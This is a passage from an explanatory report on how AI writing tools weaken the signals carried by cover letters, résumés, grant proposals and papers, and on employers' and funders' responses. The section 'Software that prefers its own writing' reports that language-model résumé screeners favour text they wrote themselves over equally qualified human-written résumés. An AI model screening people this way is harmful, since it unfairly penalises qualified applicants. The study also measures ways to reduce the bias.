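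"Ability" here means whatever makes a worker more willing to put effort into a letter. Employers would have paid $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. Little of this ability was visible outside the letter, since a worker's country, reputation and speed in replying explained only about 3 percent of the variation in it. Workers may have had other abilities that showed up in their reputations, which the model treats separately.

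Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with letters that take no effort to write and so carry no information. Employers had to choose by bids and visible profile information. They hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers who needed higher pay did worst, getting 24 percent fewer jobs.

Prices explain part of this change. Without letters, employers give more weight to low bids, and abler workers tend to have a higher c, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. The correlation is weak, at 0.19, but the cheapest applicants are therefore somewhat less able on average. If the ablest workers had also been the cheapest, price competition would have sorted them well enough without letters.

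Wages in the simulation fell by 5 percent. Workers' surplus, meaning their gain from the jobs minus the costs of getting and doing them, fell by 4 percent, even after counting the time they saved on writing. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1 percent, because they paid less for weaker workers. Total surplus fell by 1 percent. Employers as a group avoided a loss only because all the bids fell together, and an individual employer would still have gained from a way to identify the best applicants.

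These numbers come from a simulation that treats cover letters as worthless. Employers in 2024 still paid something for a tailored letter, so the simulation probably overstates the loss up to that point. It also leaves out AI's other effects, such as changes in how well people code. After ChatGPT, the real market moved in a similar direction. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, and employers filled about 3 percent fewer of their jobs. But the number of applicants per job had also doubled, which alone could have lowered the winning bids.

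### Who gained from the AI writer

The simulation describes a market in which letters tell employers nothing about applicants. On the real site, only workers with a Plus membership, at $8.95 a month, or a more expensive one could use the AI writer. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses this difference in access to measure the tool's effect on the workers who had it. The researchers compared how results changed for these workers and for others after the tool launched on April 19, using 2.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and might have helped one group more than the other. The researchers allowed for this, but had to assume that GPT-4's effect had settled by the time the tool launched.

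The measure of tailoring was how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance that the employer would contact the worker by 3.6 percentage points, from about 7 percent. The estimate for employer contact is imprecise, and the gain faded after two months even though the letters stayed just as tailored. Employers may have learned to recognize AI letters or to give less weight to tailoring. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

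Even the early gain does not show that the tool made workers better off as a group. They were competing for the same jobs, so when an employer contacted a worker with an AI letter, another worker probably missed out. The measured effect includes both the first worker's gain and the other's loss.

Weaker writers improved the most. The paper gives two figures for the gap between the best and worst writers, 27 percent in one summary and half in another. Its main estimates imply that a worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about a third less from access to the tool. In Spence's model, a signal weakens when the cost gap narrows in this way.

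After the tool launched, the link between tailoring a cover letter and being contacted by the employer weakened by 51 percent, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer weakened by 79 percent. These figures are consistent with Galdin and Silbert's, but they are not independent confirmation because the two teams studied the same site over some of the same months.

Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews. The link between a worker's review score and being contacted grew by 5 percent, but the link with getting an offer did not change. This shift was small compared with the weakening of the letters, and it favors people who already have reviews. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71 percent of applicants had never had a job through the site, and a good letter had been one of the few ways they could stand out.

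Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that employers hired equally good people. A job still counts as filled if it goes to the fifth-best applicant, who may also build an acceptable website.

Users sent more than three-quarters of their AI letters within a minute of clicking the button. Letters edited for 3.5 minutes longer (one standard deviation) were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to lead to an offer, an increase equal to half the average offer rate for AI letters. This compares applications by the same worker, so it doesn't merely reflect better workers editing more. But people may well spend longer on the jobs that suit them best, and the researchers do not claim that editing caused the offers.

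### Writing help that did not mislead employers

A large trial from before ChatGPT points the other way. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment on 480,948 people who registered with an online labor market in June and July 2021. (Emma van Inwegen now publishes as Emma Wiles.) A random half got a tool that underlined errors in their résumés and suggested corrections, like a spelling and grammar checker, but did not write anything for them.

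People with the tool were 8 percent more likely to find work in the following weeks, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 percent. They did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the difference came from how employers responded to the résumés. Most of the résumés that improved had been badly written.

If good writing had been a signal of ability, the tool would have led employers to unknowingly hire worse workers, and they should have been disappointed afterwards. But in the private ratings employers gave at the end of each job, workers who had the tool averaged 8.84 out of 10 and those who did not averaged 8.835. Employers on such sites rate generously, which makes small differences hard to see. Still, the researchers calculated that they would probably have detected the problem if the extra people hired had been a fifth of a standard deviation worse.

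van Inwegen and colleagues explain this with what they call the clarity view. An employer might reject a designer because her résumé is so garbled that he cannot tell which software she knows. Correcting the errors lets him see what she can do, and the match gets better. In the rival "signaling view", the errors themselves are the information, and correcting them hides a weak candidate.

The trial shows that this kind of help did not mislead employers, but it could not establish whether jobseekers as a whole gained. Some people hired because of the tool probably took jobs that others would have got, and the researchers could not measure how many. They expected this effect to be small, and even welcome if newcomers were gaining at the expense of established workers.

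### Better letters, same chances

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and two other economists at Tilburg University tested ChatGPT on more conventional job applications. In the spring of 2024, they gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. One randomly chosen group had ChatGPT 3.5 and a ten-minute lesson in using it, while the other group's computers blocked it. Two recruiters from the company, who didn't know about the experiment, then graded each letter and said how likely they would be to invite the student to an interview.

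The letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, and weaker letters improved most. But the recruiters were not clearly more likely to want to interview the students. Their interest depended mostly on how clear the letter was and how well the student explained why they wanted the job, while the improvement came mainly in the opening and closing paragraphs. Students asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation about as often as for anything else, but this had little effect. ChatGPT also cut grammatical errors by more than a third, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

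The interview result is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were so few students. The estimate is compatible with ChatGPT cutting the odds of a strong recommendation by more than half or more than doubling them. The students also used an old model, so Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, argues in SUFE's university newsletter (*AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, 2026) that the estimates are conservative. A model that could write a convincing paragraph about why someone wants to work at Rabobank might well have changed the recruiters' minds.

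In a second experiment, 401 recruiters working online each graded five of the letters. They correctly identified whether ChatGPT had helped with a letter 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told them which letters ChatGPT had helped with, they did not give those letters lower grades, but they gave higher grades to strong letters that students had written alone and were more likely to want to interview the writers. This finding rests on very few letters, since the full set had 12 and only two of the strong ones came from students without ChatGPT.

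Abbas Nejad and colleagues also built a model in which the best graduates produce the most at the best firms. When AI improves the weakest letters most, firms rank applicants less accurately, and some graduates end up in the wrong jobs. They estimate a loss of up to 0.8 percent compared with a market without AI. Like the 1 percent in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions, especially the assumption that it matters a lot which firm hires which graduate.

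### Why the findings differ

The résumé tool corrected what people had written about themselves without changing the facts, and employers lose nothing from such corrections. Freelancer.com's tool wrote the whole letter, including the references to the job post that used to show employers that a worker had read it carefully.

The number of errors to correct also matters. About 8 percent of the words in the résumé trial's control group had errors, compared with 2.8 percent in the Dutch students' letters, according to Abbas Nejad and colleagues. Most people in the résumé trial came from countries where English is not the main language, so clearer writing could reveal a lot about them. The students had all taken degrees taught in English, so a grammar checker was less useful to them.

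In 2021, employers also had little reason to doubt that a well-written résumé was the applicant's own work. By 2024, recruiters in the second Dutch experiment assumed that 61 percent of applicants used AI. Once employers expect applicants to use AI, they discount good writing from everyone, including people who wrote without it.

A trial that helps some applicants does not measure what happens when the whole market gets the same help. Van Inwegen told Business Insider that if everyone used ChatGPT on their résumés and cover letters, employers could no longer learn anything about applicants from the quality of the writing. Her own trial could not test this. The Freelancer.com studies come closer because they capture how employers adjusted to a tool that many workers had, but their comparisons over time are less reliable than a randomized trial.

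The findings are therefore compatible. AI help may benefit a Pakistani programmer with poor English because employers can understand what she can do. But it can also make letters on the site less useful to employers overall, and another able programmer whose careful letters used to set her apart can lose work.

### Lost information or wasted effort

On Freelancer.com, cover letters got better when writing became easier, but the average time workers spent on each one fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Able workers did not regain their lead by writing better letters, probably because everyone could now write the best letter possible for a $150 job. This resembles the signaling example in which letters have a maximum quality, rather than the one with no limit, where able applicants respond to easier writing with ever better letters.

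The main harm from AI letters on the site is therefore lost information. Workers put less effort into each letter, which offsets part of the harm, as in the simulation. The loss mostly hurts able workers without a long record of reviews, while less able workers gain and employers as a group are barely affected.

Applicants spent less time on each application after ChatGPT, but more time in total on each job. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. At the average time per application, that is about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before and 68 minutes after. The extra 25 minutes, shared among dozens of people, is worth little compared with a $97 difference between a strong worker and a weak one. But employers also have more applications to read or ignore.

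## Mass job applications and automated screening

An employer that receives more applications than it can read must reject some of them unread, and software makes that easy. Job seekers who expect software to reject them then have a reason to apply to more jobs. Daniel Chait, head of the hiring-software firm Greenhouse, calls this cycle the "AI doom loop" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a ‘vicious cycle’*).

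### When everyone applies to twice as many jobs

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people are looking for work and there are 100 jobs. Each person applies to ten, so each job gets 100 applications. An employer who spends three minutes on each needs five hours to read them all, and each person has about a 10 percent chance of getting a job.

AI then makes it easy to apply to 20 jobs. If only one person does this, her chance of getting a job roughly doubles. Once everyone does, each job gets 200 applications, but there are still only 100 jobs, so each person's chance is back at 10 percent. Anyone who returns to ten applications has a chance of about 5 percent.

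Reading all 200 applications would take an employer ten hours. If he spends only five and has software reject half of them first, an hour spent tailoring a letter is half as likely to help the applicant, because the software may reject it before anyone reads it. An unread AI letter wastes much less time. So applicants tailor less and send more applications. Employers then receive more letters but have less reason to read them, since quick letters reveal little about the applicants, and they respond with stricter filters.

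The example assumes the software rejects applications more or less at random. If applicants differed in ability and the software reliably kept the better half, the employer would choose from a larger pool in the same five hours and might hire someone better.

### What the 2026 figures count

Most of the figures come from firms that sell hiring software, which measure their own customers and benefit when employers feel swamped. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analyzes 109 million applications that passed through Ashby's software, and Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million American applications. HR Dive (2026) relays figures from Employ, and BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* relays figures from iCIMS. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post from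 a firm that sells résumé checks, summarizes a report by Workday.

| Source | Measure | Applications | Time to fill a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, from Ashby | Average per hire, early 2026 | 291 (121 in early 2021) | Median 56 days for business jobs, 76 for technical ones |
| Greenhouse | Per hire, January to August 2026 | 194 | 62 days |
| HR Dive, from Employ | Average per job, 2025 | 258 (207 in 2024) | 63.5 days (67.7 in 2024) |
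| Past the Bots, from Workday | Median per filled job, October 2026 report | 69 (58 a year earlier) | About 60 days |
| BioSpectrum Jobs, from iCIMS | Average per open job, April 2026 | 31 | Not given |

The numbers differ so much partly because the firms count different things. Greenhouse's figure includes applications for openings that closed without a hire, which were a third of the total. A median, such as Workday's, is unaffected by the few jobs that attract thousands of people. The mix of customers also affects the figures. In Greenhouse's data, small businesses got 474 applications per hire and the largest companies 171. This seems at odds with Chait's advice in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) to look beyond famous employers, although large companies may get fewer applications per hire because they can hire several people from one advertisement.

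Most job seekers now use AI, but surveys differ on how many. Workday reports 84 percent. CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026) found that 64 percent of 3,207 candidates in Britain used it, up from just under 50 percent the year before. In *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, Burleigh (2026) reports that the company is comparing current applications with those in the years before the pandemic. This rise is far smaller than the one in Ashby's data, but LinkedIn counts applications, while Ashby counts applications per hire, which also go up when employers hire fewer people.

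Hiring has not become slower in the past few years. Ashby's hiring times have been steady since 2023, Employ's fell slightly, and SHRM's *2026 Recruiting Executives Benchmarking* (2026) reports a fall in the median time for non-executive jobs. In *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026), an Indeed spokesman said that filling a job takes almost 25 percent longer than before the pandemic. These findings can both be true because Indeed's comparison starts earlier. The extra applications mostly end in early rejections. In Ashby's data, 7 to 8 percent of applications led to an interview in 2021, compared with about 4 percent now.

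### How much of the rise is due to AI

Part of the rise in applications per hire comes from weaker hiring. According to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* (2026), recruiting teams that use its software are 14 percent smaller than in 2021, and each recruiter handles 93 percent more applications. Total applications have therefore grown by about two-thirds. Hiring is 30 percent below its 2021 level, so there are about 2.4 times as many applications per hire, which matches Ashby's figure. If hiring had not fallen, applications per hire would be only about 1.7 times their 2021 level.

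AI probably explains only some of those extra applications, since people also apply for more jobs when they are out of work. Ashby's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity* shows that applications per hire in Europe, the Middle East and Africa jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT had just come out. From January to August 2026, applications to Greenhouse's customers stayed flat while hires rose 27.7 percent, so applications per hire fell by about a fifth, even though AI was as easy to use as before. Joveo, which sells recruitment advertising, found no growth in the supply of candidates for nursing, electrical and truck-driving jobs, although nurses can use the same chatbots as other applicants.

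Official statistics do not separate the two causes either. Information Age's *Too many applicants, not enough jobs* (2026) cites Australian government data showing that a fifth of job seekers named competition from other applicants as their main difficulty. Applications per advertisement on the job site Seek rose nearly 20 percent in a year. But Australian unemployment has also risen, from 3.4 percent in 2022 to 4.7 percent.

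The closest thing to a test is a study of Freelancer.com, where Cui and colleagues found no large increase in applications after the site introduced its one-click tool for writing cover letters. They point out that the site limits how freely people can apply, and they expect a much larger increase without such limits. The number of applicants per job on the site doubled after ChatGPT's release, but over a longer period in which many other things changed.

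AI may also have reduced the number of jobs. *You're (not) Hired (2026)*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Employment of young workers there dropped 12 percent over ten quarters. If AI caused that drop, it is partly responsible for the weak job market. But research led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, described in The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline*, found that prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, months before the release.

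### Software that prefers its own writing

An automated filter can favor résumés for reasons other than the applicants' qualifications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common and had seven language models write new versions. When the models then judged the résumés, most strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

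A filter that favors AI-written résumés gives every applicant a reason to use AI, even if it doesn't make the résumé any better. The advantage depends on some rivals writing their own résumés, so it disappears once everyone uses the same tool. Applicants may not have to guess which model the employer uses. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference between résumés they wrote and those other models wrote, but DeepSeek-V3 did favor its own.

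Employers can reduce screening models' bias toward AI-written résumés with simple changes. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In a Greenhouse survey that Walker cites, only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their software was not removing qualified people.

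### AI interviewers

A résumé filter rejects applicants based on information they have already sent, while an interview collects more. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel tested AI interviewers on about 70,000 people applying for real jobs. They randomly assigned 53,660 applicants to an AI voice agent or a human recruiter and let others choose, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

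Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that they were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. Because these two increases are almost equal, those who started after an AI interview stayed at about the same rate as those who started after a human one. The AI seems to have helped recruiters find a larger number of acceptable candidates, but not candidates who were more likely to stay. If the number of jobs was limited, some of the extra offers may otherwise have gone to applicants who spoke to a human, so a firm that switched entirely to AI might see a smaller gain.

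eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. In Walker's figures, 38 percent of American job seekers said they had walked away from a job because it involved an AI interview.

*Better Together (2025)*, which tests AI interviews in software hiring, suggests why interviews can be so useful. In one experiment, the AI gave about 21 percent of the applicants who finished the interview the lowest possible rating in a required skill they had listed, such as JavaScript. The researchers had no data on how well the people hired did their jobs.

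Interviews also take applicants' time, even when a machine conducts them. This limits how many interviews an applicant can do, so they restore some of the effort that AI removed from applying, as long as candidates answer the questions themselves. In a Greenhouse survey reported in FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*, 32 percent of recruiters said they had seen candidates use AI during interviews.

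### Meetings, trials and referrals

Employers can avoid that problem by meeting candidates in person. *‘AI killed the cover letter’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, now pays less attention to letters from would-be research assistants and more to whether they take his course or come to his office hours. He expects applicants to show interest in a firm by having coffee with its employees, because applicants can't spend the same hour at another firm.

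A work trial, in which a candidate does a sample of the job under supervision, tests ability more directly than an interview does. In a survey by Arctic Shores (2026), which sells assessments, 39 percent of British hiring managers said that people who had interviewed well turned out unable to do the job.

Trials take too much time to offer to everyone. An hour each for Ashby's average of 291 applicants would take 291 hours per hire, and employers now spend about 23 hours interviewing for a technical job. They can try out only a few people, so they need another way to choose them.

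Employers often rely on referrals from people they trust. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) cites research in which referred workers often stay longer or produce more. It also warns that professional networks depend on class, gender, geography and family background. Capable graduates whose parents know nobody in the industry lose out, as do newcomers to the country. Coffee meetings have a similar weakness. In Spence's theory, a signal works because it is easier for able people to send, but a coffee meeting in London is easiest for people who already live there and have the afternoon free. Some young Indians are reportedly offering their first month's salary for a successful referral. If employees start selling referrals, employers will learn less from each one.

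The shift towards referrals is more evident in commentary than in hiring data. Among Ashby's customers, the share of hires that came through referrals fell to about 17 percent by early 2026, while the share who had simply applied rose from 38 percent in early 2021 to 52 percent.

### The case for cheaper applications

That rise supports a more hopeful view, in which easier applications help people whom the old system shut out. People without contacts have to apply cold, and someone who needed a whole evening to write one letter in English can use AI to apply to several jobs instead. The résumé trial by van Inwegen and colleagues showed that writing help can get more people hired without disappointing employers. Employers may also gain from a wider pool. In the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026), a survey of over 1,000 British personnel staff, 33 percent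 saw more applications from suitable candidates, although 58 percent saw more from unsuitable ones.

Each cold application is still less likely to lead to a job than it was in early 2021. If nearly all the applications in Ashby's data came from people applying directly, about one in 320 led to a job then and about one in 560 does now. A job seeker has to send about three-quarters more applications to have the same chance of being hired. With AI that may take less time than before, so she could still be better off. The résumé trial is the best evidence that newcomers gain, but it took place in 2021, when few of their rivals had similar help. Ashby's figures do not show whether the people now getting jobs by applying directly are newcomers or people who would once have been hired through someone they knew.

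## Grant applications and research papers

Researchers are tempted to submit more grant proposals and papers, just as job seekers are tempted to send more applications, but in research other researchers do most of the judging. When a biologist writes three proposals a year instead of one, her colleagues have more to read, and she has more to read when they do the same.

### A fixed budget and shared reviewers

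A public research agency usually has a fixed annual budget, so if every scientist in a field submits twice as many proposals, the agency funds about as many projects as before and rejects many more. The 2011 paper *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* reports that the US National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in most fields, awards 96 percent of its money through competitive review. The number of proposals the foundation received had risen by 40 percent since 2001, and the share it funded had fallen from 27 percent in 2002 to 20–22 percent in 2004–2008.

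The paper calls this situation the Scientist's Dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if neither did. A scientist who wants funding should send as many proposals as she can, but if all scientists agreed to send fewer, they might have the same chances and more time for research.

Reviewers' time is limited too. Most reviewers are scientists who compete for grants themselves, and reviewing takes time from their own work. An applicant has to write her proposals, but other people do nearly all the work of judging them, so she has a reason to send too many. In the terms of the contest models, an extra proposal has little value in itself and takes a lot of effort to evaluate.

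Grant funding is close to a pure contest only in the short run, because a government that sees its agencies turn away good projects may raise their budgets. Some of the effort put into applications is also useful, since a clear proposal helps reviewers pick the better project and writing one may help a researcher plan the work.

### How much effort grant competitions waste

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, examine how much the effort of competing for grants reduces a funding program's benefit to science. The funder in their model uses proposals only to identify the most promising ideas, so writing them takes researchers' time away from science. Gross and Bergstrom find that the wasted effort may be comparable to the scientific value of all the research the program funds, especially when it can fund only a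 few proposals.

A simplified example shows how the waste can get so large. Suppose 100 researchers have one idea each, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 days of a researcher's time, and the funder can support 20 of them. Reviewers cannot see directly how good an idea is, but they can see how much work went into the proposal. The 20 researchers with the best ideas must each spend 80 days on their proposals to win, because the researcher in 21st place has an idea worth 80 days and would be willing to work up to that long for a grant. Together the winners spend 1,600 days to get grants for ideas worth 1,810, so competition uses up 88 percent of the benefit. If the funder could support 50 ideas, each winner would have to spend only 50 days, and the waste would be 66 percent.

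If AI halves the time it takes to write a proposal of a given quality, the winners have to write better proposals until they are spending 80 days again, as in the contest between ten equal rivals.

Proposals have page limits, however, and beyond some point more work doesn't improve them. Suppose the 80-day proposal was already as good as a proposal can be, and AI lets anyone write an equally good one in 40 days. Reviewers can no longer tell the applicants apart and have to choose more or less at random. Anyone whose chance of a grant is worth more than 40 days will apply. In this example, the 33 researchers with the best ideas apply and spend 1,320 days in total, and the 20 funded ideas are together worth 1,680 days on average. The funder supports somewhat weaker ideas than before, but the net gain to science is 360 days instead of 210. Gross and Bergstrom compare ordinary grant competitions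 with partial lotteries, which save effort in a similar way.

The example leaves out the extra time it takes to review 33 proposals instead of 20. It also assumes reviewers learn only how much work went into a proposal. If AI-written text hides weak ideas that an expert would otherwise spot, the loss from worse choices is larger than in the example.

### AI in American grant proposals

Researchers rarely see rejected grant proposals because agencies keep them confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained them from two large American research universities. They collected about 1,600 proposals to the NSF and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with planned start dates between 2021 and 2025.

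The researchers took grant abstracts from 2021, before AI writing tools were common, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, and used the differences to estimate the share of sentences in later abstracts that AI had written or changed. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had affected roughly 10 to 15 percent of the sentences.

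Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement (the 25th). If one proposal in five normally succeeds, a four-point increase raises the chance of funding by a fifth. They found no significant association at the NSF, but they had fewer than half as many proposals there and so were less likely to detect a small one.

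The study compares different proposals by the same investigator, so the result does not come from better scientists using more AI. But scientists may use AI more for some kinds of proposals than for others. If they write their boldest proposals without AI and use it for safe extensions of earlier work, which reviewers may like better anyway, AI would seem to help even if it had no effect. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations. Two universities also cannot represent the whole country, and the method covers only abstracts, so it misses AI used to plan experiments or draft a budget.

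Because the NIH's budget is fixed, any advantage an applicant gains from AI should disappear once everyone uses it, as it does for the ten applicants with better cover letters.

AI use may still affect which research gets done. Qian and colleagues measured each abstract's distinctiveness by comparing it with the projects the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, high AI involvement was associated with lower distinctiveness than low involvement, by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. To check whether AI had merely made the wording more uniform, they compared 2021 abstracts with versions rewritten by AI. The two were almost equally distinctive, which suggests that the ideas themselves were closer to recent work. A funder that wants to support unusual projects might care more about this than about the time applicants spend on proposals.

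### The NIH's limit of six applications

NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. It responded with two rules for applications due on or after September 25, 2025.

The first rule limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, and an application with several principal investigators counts toward each one's limit. Training and conference grants are exempt.

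Under the second rule, the agency will not consider an application if AI substantially developed it or any of its sections, because the NIH expects applicants to propose original ideas. Researchers may still use AI for limited help preparing an application. The agency uses software to detect AI-written text. If it finds such text after making an award, it may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity, refuse to cover some costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

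The limit on applications affects few people directly. The NIH describes the share of investigators who had averaged more than six a year as "relatively low", without giving a figure. This keeps the burden of the rule small, but also limits how much it can reduce the number of applications. Suppose 98 of 100 investigators send two applications a year and the other two send 20 each. The limit cuts the total from 236 to 208, or by 12 percent. If AI later leads the 98 to send three each, which the rule allows, the total rises to 306.

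The limit does stop extreme cases, which can burden reviewers heavily because 40 applications from one person need as many reviews as single applications from 40 people. It also changes an investigator's incentives before she reaches it. With six applications a year, she has a reason to choose her best ideas and develop them properly, and she can put the time AI saves her on each proposal into research.

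The limit is harder on some investigators than on others. A scientist whose salary and staff depend on grants may have relied on sending many applications. A joint application counts toward the limit of six for each investigator leading it, so someone near the limit has a reason to turn down a joint project. Resubmissions also count, so revising a rejected proposal leaves room for one fewer new proposal. A large laboratory can get around the limit by naming other senior members as principal investigators.

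The rule against AI-written applications is much harder to enforce, because the notice does not define "substantially developed" and scientists write proposals in private over weeks or months. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) shows why counting typical AI words is an unreliable way to catch such applications. Naser searched 221,425 abstracts of grants funded by the NSF, the NIH and UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, for 68 words and phrases that AI tends to overuse. After ChatGPT's release, these terms became 52 percent more frequent at the NSF, 27 percent at the NIH and 54 percent at the British agency.

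In the most recent quarters of 2026, the frequency of telltale AI words in grant abstracts was well below its peak at the NSF and the British agency but still rising at the NIH. The decline might mean that scientists were using less AI, that newer models use fewer of these words, or that scientists have learned to remove them. The rise at the NIH does not show that its rule has failed, because an abstract appears in the data only after the agency has funded the project, often many months after the scientist wrote it.

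If detection is unreliable, the ban may mainly hurt the applicants who obey it. Nearly all the NIH proposals that Qian and colleagues studied predate the rule, so their data cannot show whether it has changed anyone's behavior.

### More papers for the same reviewers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers and reject most of them. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The organizers had trouble finding enough qualified reviewers and keeping decisions consistent across so many papers. At ICML, another leading conference, submissions rose from 9,653 in 2024 to 12,107 in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*.

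Much of this growth has little to do with AI writing tools. Submissions to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) more than doubled, from 1,996 in 2015 to 4,752 in 2019, well before ChatGPT, as more people entered the field. These figures come from *IJCAI 2026* (2025), a page on the conference-tracking website MyHuiban. It also lists 5,651 submissions in 2024 and 5,404 in 2025, so IJCAI was not part of the latest rise.

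Unlike a grant budget, the number of papers a conference accepts can grow. ICML accepted 2,944 papers in 2024 and 3,260 in 2025, an 11 percent increase, while submissions rose 25 percent. The growth in submissions lowered authors' chance of acceptance but still produced more published papers.

The most prestigious journals behave more like grant agencies. Wang cites research by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna on the top five economics journals, where submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s while the number of published articles fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15 percent to 6 percent, and the average published paper became nearly three times as long. Editors and referees asked for more checks and analyses, and authors supplied them because their careers depended on getting published. Some of those checks presumably made the findings more reliable. AI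 makes such additions easier to produce, so referees may ask for even more.

### What AI has done to output and quality

Preprints show how much researchers are writing because they are posted online before peer review and aren't limited by journal space. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., Science, December 2025) examined three large preprint archives. It counted scientists as AI adopters once a detection method first flagged one of their papers for AI use, and compared them with similar scientists whose papers had not been flagged. Scientists posted between 24 and 89 percent more papers after adopting AI, depending on the group.

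Bergeaud, Bosquet and Renault argue in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that this way of dating adoption would show a gain even if AI had no effect, because someone who writes more papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged. Université Paris-Saclay summarizes their argument.

Suppose a scientist writes a paper every two months on average, and the detector flags a random fifth of her papers whether or not she used AI. Before the first flag, only her unflagged papers count, and she writes those at four-fifths of her true rate. After it, all her papers count, so her output seems to rise by 25 percent even though her work hasn't changed. This bias may not explain the whole increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found, but it probably makes their estimates too high, and it could account for most or all of the gain at the lower end of their range.

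Kusumegi and colleagues' other main finding does not depend on when a scientist adopted AI. They measured how complex the writing in each paper was. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing did better in peer review. Papers written with AI were more complex on average, but among these, the more complex ones did worse. Before AI, sophisticated prose was often a sign of careful work, but reviewers and editors who rely on it now are more likely to be misled. Tailored cover letters on Freelancer.com also lost their link with quality, although that link did not reverse.

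One explanation for the reversal is that authors with little to report gain the most from AI's impressive wording, since a strong result can be described in plain language. Because authors decide how much to use AI, the data cannot show whether it made any particular paper worse.

Some organizers have responded by restricting AI writing. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue a point of view rather than report new results, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write substantially by themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs argued that heavy AI use in such papers brings the research community little benefit and puts peer review at acute risk. This rule seems better suited to position papers than to reports of experiments, whose readers mainly want the results.

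AI could also reduce the work of judging papers, but organizers have been cautious so far. IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition* lets reviewers use AI to make their reports easier to read, but only after removing anything that could identify the paper or the people involved. In a discussion at the 2026 conference, the computer scientist Michael Thielscher said that AI reviews had been poor compared with human ones, according to the German Informatics Society's report *IJCAI 2026* (2026). If AI reviewing improves, reviewers could handle more papers, though authors might then submit more.

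### IJCAI's $100 fee

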